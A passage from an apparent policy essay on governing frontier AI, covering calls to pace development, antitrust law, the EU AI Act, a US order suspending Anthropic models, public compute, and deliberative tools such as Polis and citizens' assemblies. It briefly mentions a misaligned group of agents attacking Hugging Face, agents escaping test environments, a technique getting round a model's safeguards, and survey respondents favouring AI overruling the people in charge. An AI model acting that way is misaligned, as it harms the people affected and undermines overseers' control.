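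The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Among their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI was vague about timing, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

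### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned group of agents could do. He worried that a more capable group might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He gave no calculation for this guess, but he made it despite having a commercial reason to reassure people.

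He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, examine its training methods and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
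- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI later made the same commitment to evaluators.

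By late November, Anthropic's evaluators had started work, and the White House Accord had called for broadly similar checks at six companies. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect trade secrets. Better intentions will not remove that conflict, because an evaluator who can see everything an employee sees can also learn the secrets a competitor would most want.

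Some critics object to the proposal's source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but Anthropic's stake in this one means that somebody else should set the limits.

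### Competition law

The Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890 to break up cartels, is an obstacle to Amodei's second step because Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause looks very much like one.

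Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show the difficulty. Testers check models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety standards. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but the companies are unlikely to all stop. If they sign a contract to stop together, the pause is more likely to hold, but the contract is evidence of an unlawful agreement. A middle version, in which each company signs separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

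Safety may not be a legal defence, either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

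On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow development, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes the July letter and the public replies to Amodei on 12 September. Welcoming an essay doesn't commit a company to a date or a limit, so the subscribers will probably need more definite evidence to win.

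Officials have been unsympathetic to AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

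Several current and former officials say that companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption, and they are right about some kinds of cooperation. A 2014 policy statement already lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks, so laboratories could warn one another about a new way that agents escape their test environments. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin safety work. He may be right about shared testing, but it is unclear whether companies could agree to slow development without one.

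There is also a good reason to keep the law strict. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to clean them any better than regulations required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that set a common safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it.

Legislation would avoid most of this trouble. If a statute requires every leading developer to stop at a certain threshold, companies that stop are obeying the law and don't need to prove that they didn't conspire. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass such a law.

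### The November proposals

Amodei's follow-up of 30 November outlined such a statute. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

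He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with that law to shield companies from lawsuits. These are concessions, since large companies usually prefer one national rule and as much legal protection as they can get.

Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to security and safety. The company will wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research meant to make future models more capable.

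Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one. Evaluators with real access could answer this by confirming what the company planned and then did. The blog also objects that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, although funds that track a share index had to buy them that day anyway. The delay is evidence that a leading company can afford to wait six weeks, but Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, and a smaller rival might find it harder.

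On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The main American proposals now range from voluntary checks to a ban.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

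The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict the model or make the developer withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

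For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in November, so some companies could treat it as a cost of doing business. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is harder to ignore, because using it would cut the company off from 450 million people. But the Commission might be reluctant to do so, because it would also deprive European businesses of a tool they depend on.

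The Act has a gap in its coverage of networked agents because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased internal model. Amodei's idea of regulating models before companies use them internally would close this gap, but it is still only a proposal.

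### The 18-day suspension

The US government has shown that a state can act much faster. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The same day, it announced the shutdown described earlier, which cut off all users for 18 days.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The two were also in a wider dispute because Anthropic had reportedly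 refused to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution, a mistake or a punishment.

The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* explains that American export controls had mostly covered chips and other hardware before the new order. The order affected even people who had never bought an American chip. Anthropic asked Amazon, which also sold access to the models, to withdraw them in every region, so using a German data centre would not have restored a German customer's access.

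The case is good evidence that a determined state can bind a leading AI company, but it is also a warning about who holds that power. The order targeted foreigners, who had no vote in the government that gave it and no say in when it ended. Other governments could not restore the service for their citizens. China could presumably do the same with models that run on its companies' servers. A world in which only two governments can switch off the leading systems is some way from global governance, and even further from government by the people affected.

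Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe models if the law sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would help American companies challenge a bad order. It would help a hospital in Nairobi only if foreign users could also object, or if their governments had some part in the decision.

### Lobbying, relocation and open weights

Companies can try to weaken rules before legislators pass them. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that Anthropic first opposed the bill and then wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill and the next year signed SB 53, a milder law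 that relies mainly on disclosure. Mowshowitz claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy that law and keeps another that it takes more seriously.

Lobbying can also make rules so demanding that only rich companies can meet them. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accuses the leading firms of trying to write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Legislators can guard against both dangers by getting technical advice from people the companies don't pay, which is another reason public bodies need their own experts.

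AI companies' threats to leave a jurisdiction are less serious than they sound. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave. If a company moved its head office out of Europe, European rules would still apply to what it sold there. Moving out of reach of the United States would be harder, because American export controls still apply to chips after they are shipped abroad. Relocation matters more for small developers and for training runs on rented computers, which can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

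Open-weight models are the hardest problem. The US government could stop Fable 5 because the model stayed on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. It could not do the same to a model that people have already downloaded, and they can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Running one is also fairly cheap. DeepSeek-R1 fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which costs $24 an hour to rent at $3 per chip.

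Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models on average. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days is nearly as long as that lag. If American companies waited and open-weight developers elsewhere did not slow down, the two groups could end up roughly level. The effect might be smaller, because some open-weight developers train on the answers of leading models and would slow down too.

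Rules can still help. A state can require tests before a developer releases a model's weights, and cloud companies can refuse to run a model known to be dangerous. An attack by 1,000 agents running on an open-weight model would be harder to hide than one by a single agent, because large groups of agents need a lot of computing power, which is easier to find than a file of weights. But even with all these measures, a model could do harm after its release and before anyone discovers that it is dangerous.

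### Public and shared ownership

If private ownership is the obstacle, the public could own some of the systems. Supporters often propose a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Twelve states founded CERN in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest machines alone. Its members, now 25, pay according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its convention forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

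That last rule suits particle physics better than AI. A laboratory that published everything would release more open-weight models, which nobody could recall, while one that kept its best models secret would have to decide who could use them. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, compared the EU's plan for AI "gigafactories" to CERN. The gigafactories are large computing centres that companies and researchers would share, so they resemble a pool of computing power more than a laboratory with a single research programme.

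Computing pools are easier to set up because their members don't have to agree on which model to build. India already offers researchers and start-ups subsidised time on tens of thousands of chips. African or Caribbean governments could buy computing power together and let universities adapt models to local languages. They would depend less on one company's goodwill but would still need American chips. An order like the one in June could not switch off a downloaded model running in a regional centre, though export controls could prevent the centre from replacing its hardware.

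Cooperatives would give users ownership of the systems. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks worldwide, has been a cooperative since the 1970s, owned by the financial institutions that use it. It shows that competitors can share an important network across borders, but also that a cooperative must obey the state where it has its headquarters. SWIFT is a Belgian company, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions.

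A public model can be inexpensive if it doesn't have to compete with the best. In 2025 Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million at $3 per chip-hour. This excludes the cost of staff, failed experiments and data preparation.

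A commons that wanted to keep up with the leading companies would need far more. Consider a computing site that draws one gigawatt, roughly the scale of the largest AI data centres running in 2026. At 1.4 kilowatts each, it could power about 714,000 H100-class chips. Scher and colleagues' price for 16 such chips works out at $31,250 apiece, so the chips would cost about $22.3 billion. Buildings and electrical equipment, at a typical $12 million per megawatt, would add $12 billion. The yearly cost might look like this:

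| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Replaced every four years | $5.6 billion |
| Buildings and electrical equipment | Last 20 years | $0.6 billion |
| Electricity | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.7 billion |
| Staff | 2,000 people at $500,000 each | $1.0 billion |
| Total | | $7.9 billion |

The initial outlay of about $34 billion is close to the €30–35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated for the first three years of a European "CERN for AI". The true cost could well be higher, because these figures exclude interest and data and are based on chips used mainly for research. Serving hundreds of millions of users would require more chips. Newer chips would each cost more but do more work.

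Even so, rich governments could afford $7.9 billion a year. It comes to about $18 for each resident of the European Union, or about five times CERN's budget. A 1.1% levy on the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would also cover it, but all four are American, and Congress would be unlikely to tax them to fund a foreign laboratory. Other countries could tax the companies' local sales, but that could start a trade dispute. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A cooperative with 50 million members would have to charge each of them about $13 a month, which is less than many people pay for a private AI subscription. But it would have to raise $34 billion before it had a product to offer.

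A competitive public model would also add another developer to the race, and owning it wouldn't give anyone authority over OpenAI or DeepSeek. A smaller public laboratory might do more to control networked systems. With 10,000 chips, costing about $310 million, it could run agents from several companies in the same simulated market and look for the kind of failure that closed the pharmacy in Lisbon. It would train experts who didn't depend on the companies for their pay, and poorer countries could send staff to work there. Companies would have little reason to hand over their newest agents for such tests, so governments would have to require it by law.

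## Whether the public can share in governing AI across the world

Laws and public laboratories would give governments more power over AI companies, but they would not give ordinary people a part in the decisions. Companies, governments and charities have tried to involve the public on a small scale. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a case book of more than 80 such exercises on AI in the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. Many people are evidently willing to take part, but it is less clear how often the exercises changed what people in power did.

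### How Polis finds common ground

Several of these exercises use Polis, free software for large online discussions. An organiser posts a question and a few opening statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and can add statements for others to vote on. They can't reply to one another, which removes much of the temptation to pick fights.

The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. One statistical method turns the table into a flat map on which people who voted alike appear close together, and another divides the map into groups. The software has no data on who is left-wing or who owns a shop, so the groups come entirely from the votes.

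Suppose 100 people discuss AI agents that visit online shops. Polis sorts them into group A, 80 people who mostly like using agents, and group B, 20 people, most of whom turn out to run shops.

| Statement | A agrees (of 80) | B agrees (of 20) | All who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents should be free to visit any public website | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80% | 0.19 |
| An agent should identify its owner | 60 (75%) | 16 (80%) | 76% | 0.60 |
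| Shops should be able to charge agents for each visit | 8 (10%) | 18 (90%) | 26% | 0.09 |

The score, which Polis users call group-aware consensus, is the share of group A that agrees multiplied by the share of group B that agrees. The first statement would win a simple vote, but Polis ranks the second higher because most people in both groups accept it. If nobody in one group agrees with a statement, its score is zero, however large the other group is.

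This system favors vague statements such as "AI should be respectful," which few people dispute but which settle very little. Multiplying the groups' acceptance rates also gives each group something close to a veto, which becomes a problem when there are many groups. In a worldwide discussion with ten groups, if 90% of people in each of nine groups accept a statement but only 10% of the tenth do, it would score about 0.04.

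### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of principles that the model learns to follow when choosing between possible answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial that included them had produced poor data.

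The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that this kind of training could not implement, such as having the AI report crimes. The participants fell into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's ideas put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people than Anthropic's did.

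Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution did about as well as the other at language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a thousand people with no special training can write usable rules for a chatbot.

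*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that this scoring is a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right, because the scoring protects a minority that votes as a bloc and can block any statement, but not people who are too few or too scattered to form a group. If 5% of each group rejects a statement for a very good reason and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

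Anthropic kept the final say. In March 2024 it added one principle to Claude's constitution because of the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and other contributors as authors. The political theorist Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it. In 2025 Anthropic's AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for, but they did not vote on any rules.

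Other companies have kept similar control. In 2022 Meta had nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss harassment in its virtual reality products in small online groups, and it later held forums on generative AI. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. Public views had a more direct effect in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for which the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about the document that sets out how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI decided which changes to make, and these affected a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

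The companies also limited what the public could discuss. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study could shape how a chatbot behaved, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build the next model or what its agents should be allowed to do to other companies' agents.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis only ranks statements that people submit. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that writes new ones, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings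 as votes. The members then vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, which the machine revises. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the original study, published in 2024. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no overall preference. The groups also ended less divided than they began. Participants had the final say on their group's statement, but DeepMind's researchers chose the questions, and no government had promised to act on the answers.

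An AI mediator could steer a group without anyone noticing. The Habermas Machine at first weighed majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism it gave the minority more than its share. Some people would welcome that, but a group that discusses one question for 15 minutes can't detect it. Tessler and colleagues point out that the rule for counting votes is a separate part of the system, so organisers can inspect and change it. This is a good answer for the counting, but it doesn't help with the language models that draft the statements and predict the votes.

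Landemore mentions an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. A drafting model with those leanings might keep a religious group's conclusion but drop the religious reason for it, and people from other backgrounds would not see what was missing. Organisers could reduce the risk by giving the same opinions to models from several companies and publishing all the drafts. Participants should also be able to reject every draft and write their own.

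Critics also object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas did not want discussion organised around consensus. The objection matters whatever Habermas meant, because a smooth joint statement can hide from people the strongest reason against a rule they will live under.

*Habermolt* (2026) identifies time as a more practical limit. AI can read thousands of opinions at once, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and most people have other things to do.

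### Giving your vote to someone else

Delegated or "liquid" voting is an older attempt to save people's time. Each member can vote on an issue directly or give her vote to anyone she trusts, who can pass it on together with his own. She can choose different delegates for different subjects and take her vote back at any time. The Kenyan shopkeeper might vote on payment agents herself but give her vote on chip security to an engineer she knows. Liquid voting falls somewhere between Rousseau's system, in which citizens make the laws themselves, and Kelsen's, in which voters can dismiss parliament only at elections.

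The known fault of liquid voting is that votes pile up on a few delegates. Germany's Pirate Party used liquid voting software in the early 2010s, and at one point a linguistics professor held more than 160 other members' votes. Researchers later studied the party's records and found that these delegates rarely used their power to overturn what most members wanted. But these were members of one small party. In a worldwide vote, if a tenth of Cristiano Ronaldo's more than 600 million Instagram followers delegated their votes to him, he would have more votes than Kenya has people.

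Giving many votes to one delegate can also lead to worse decisions, even when the delegate is honest and well informed. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. If all 101 give their votes to an expert who is right 80% of the time, the group will be right only 80% of the time. Each vote is now better informed, but the expert's mistakes affect all of them and can't cancel out.

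A network could cap how many votes one person may hold, or it could have each voter name two acceptable delegates and give the vote to whichever holds fewer. Either rule would help, though a popular delegate could get around a cap by telling followers to choose his friends. Freeman's informal leaders would still exist under liquid voting, but everyone could see how many votes they held, and voters could take them back.

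*Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. If everyone had their own representative, no celebrity would collect other people's votes. But if a billion representatives ran on one company's model, a bias in that model could shift a billion votes at once, and counting the representatives would not reveal it. The Collective Intelligence Project has begun testing how accurately models reproduce the views of different groups, which people would need to know before relying on such a representative.

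### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project also asks people in over 70 countries what they want from AI. Its Global Dialogues, held online, collect people's reasons as well as their answers. The project recruits participants to be representative of the world's population, but about 2.2 billion people don't use the internet.

The Collective Intelligence Project's two accounts of the results don't match. *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, while *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000. The share who agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives is 37% in the first and 58% in the second. The organisation should resolve these differences if it wants governments to rely on its numbers.

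About 55% of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that, in a round about AI agents, nearly half of participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders mainly accountable. More worryingly, 28% of participants in the project's 2025 dialogues thought an AI should set aside existing rules or overrule the people in charge when it concludes that doing so would lead to a better outcome. A public with full control over AI could vote to give some of that control to AI.

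The participants did not make any decisions. The project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to question their assumptions and plan their tests of models, but none of them were required to. Google's charitable arm helps to fund the project, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are partners. These ties don't make the answers wrong, but a group that needs the companies' cooperation has less reason to ask whether those companies should be building these systems.

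### Taiwan and other assemblies

Taiwan has come closest to turning public deliberation about AI into law. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers, then chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online for a day, in groups of about ten on a platform from Stanford University, to discuss false and fraudulent content, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. Chowdhury notes in *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* that the platform uses AI to help moderate discussions and balance participation.

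The participants favoured making online platforms take more responsibility for what they carry. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and allows fines for platforms that don't. Elected legislators made the final decision, and they might have acted anyway, because the fake advertisements had made many people angry. But within four months, the assembly gave them evidence that the public would accept tough rules.

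Other assemblies have dealt with smaller questions. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens produced 20 proposals at a university-organised assembly in November 2025, as EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Both groups coped with the subject, but a county that can choose which software to buy has no power over how a company in California trains its models.

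Nearly all citizens' assemblies are advisory, so politicians can take the proposals they like and ignore the rest. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. Making the results binding is unattractive because a few hundred unelected people would be writing laws for millions. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a better model. Since 2019 its parliament has had to debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. A separate council of citizens, also chosen by lot, picks the topics, which largely answers the complaint that sponsors choose the questions.

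Deliberation can also be too slow. Tessler and colleagues describe an American consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys, which led to a fairer system after 20 years. The members in Snohomish County needed only about 25 hours each, but even that is too long during an attack by AI agents. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* sensibly gives assemblies the task of judging what society values and how much risk it will bear, for which working slowly is an advantage. An assembly could decide in advance how many innocent agents people are willing to see disconnected to stop one attack, and the duty officer would apply the answer on the day.

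The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a different criticism, which is harder to answer. It argues that researchers pay too much attention to groups chosen by lot and too little to lasting publics that shape what people do together. A trade union can campaign at the next election against a minister who broke her promises, but an assembly chosen by lot disbands once its meetings end.

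### Plans for a global assembly

No global citizens' assembly on AI appears to have been held by late 2026. The nearest precedent began in January, when 105 people from around the world met to discuss how to feed everyone while tackling climate change, as *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports. It is part of an effort to create a permanent global assembly, which Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu were among the first to back, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*.

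Landemore has the most ambitious plan for AI. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then test the draft in live online discussions. Local and national assemblies would follow, then a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. Courts could not enforce the result, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

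The first stage has an obvious flaw, since the companies would be running a consultation about their own power. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up owning the process. She admits that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. This is not very reassuring, because American women waited until 1920 for a constitutional right to vote, and people may not have that long to correct a mistake with AI.

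*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes an assembly independent of both companies and governments. They think the AI race is less like a prisoner's dilemma than a hunt in which everyone would rather cooperate but fears that someone else will leave early. The competitors therefore need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe. An assembly might be more credible in Beijing than evaluators hired by American companies. But its members would still depend on experts to tell them what was happening inside a laboratory, and China would have to believe those experts too.

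A third group wants to connect existing assemblies to international talks. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls for "docking points" where UN meetings and AI summits would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberation. The campaign launched in July alongside the UN's Global Dialogue and is aiming for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Its supporters acknowledge difficulties. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a workshop where participants worried that public engagement mainly reaches people who already have the interest, time and money. Some also distrusted the UN, citing reports that it had censored critical speeches at an earlier AI conference.

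If a global assembly of 105 people allotted seats by population, India would have about 19, the United States would have four, and Barbados would have less than a 1% chance of getting even one. A larger assembly could represent the world better. For measuring opinion, a random sample of 1,000 is accurate to within about three percentage points, whether it represents a city or the whole world. More than 18,000 people used Polis in a Finnish consultation in 2024, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), but a large group that selects itself can be less representative than a small one picked at random.

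A global assembly chosen by lottery would leave almost everyone out, even if its members perfectly represented the world's population. In ancient Athens, a large share of the roughly 30,000 male citizens served on the council of 500, because its members were replaced every year and nobody could serve more than twice. If the world picked 1,000 new members every year, an adult would have about a 1 in 116,000 chance of serving over 50 years. For everyone to serve once in that time, about 116 million people would have to serve each year. That might be possible with local assemblies, as it is with jury service, but no global body could seat that many people. A lottery would still give a shopkeeper in Kenya the same chance of serving as a billionaire in California, which no existing AI institution does.

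### Countries that receive the rules

Any global assembly would pass its advice to governments, and some governments have far more influence than others. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that, of seven international AI initiatives it reviewed, seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Participation has since widened, and all 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue in July 2026. But G7 leaders also met AI executives in France that summer, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes. When the Security Council discussed AI in September, apart from the representatives of member states, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

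Poorer states mostly ask for the means to use AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) offers a framework for AI capacity and access, among other measures, in response to gaps that UN members had named. In practice this means computing power, training, and models that work in local languages. Shared compute pools would meet part of the demand. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, suggest a body like Gavi, the alliance that has helped to immunise nearly 900 million children in developing countries. They see no chance that rich countries would simply pay compensation, since those countries have already broken promises to help with the cost of climate change.

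Poorer states have some leverage, but most of it is hard to use. Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo together mine more than a third of the world's copper, which data centres need. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies built smelters there. But an export ban aimed at AI companies would also hurt makers of cars and cables, and the country imposing it would lose export income.

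Access to customers is a more precise tool, because most users of the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. A company could afford to leave Kenya if Kenya alone demanded that every agent carry an ID, but leaving all 55 members of the African Union, with about 1.5 billion people, would be much harder. The threat is weaker because many of those people pay little or nothing for AI. Washington might also respond with tariffs, as Canada learned when it tried to tax digital services.

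A government's best bargaining chip may be an alternative supplier. In 2001 Brazil threatened to let local companies copy patented HIV drugs, and the manufacturers cut their prices. Open-weight models can play a similar role in AI, because a government that dislikes an American company's terms can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers. Strict global rules therefore conflict with poorer states' interests, since restricting open-weight models to keep dangerous systems away from careless users would also remove these states' main alternative. Gruver-Barr and LaForge oppose licensing and limits on the spread of models for roughly this reason. Poorer states might accept such limits in return for guaranteed access to good models, as many accepted nuclear inspections in return for nuclear technology, but they would need a guarantee that Washington couldn't cancel in an afternoon, as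 it did with Fable 5 in June.

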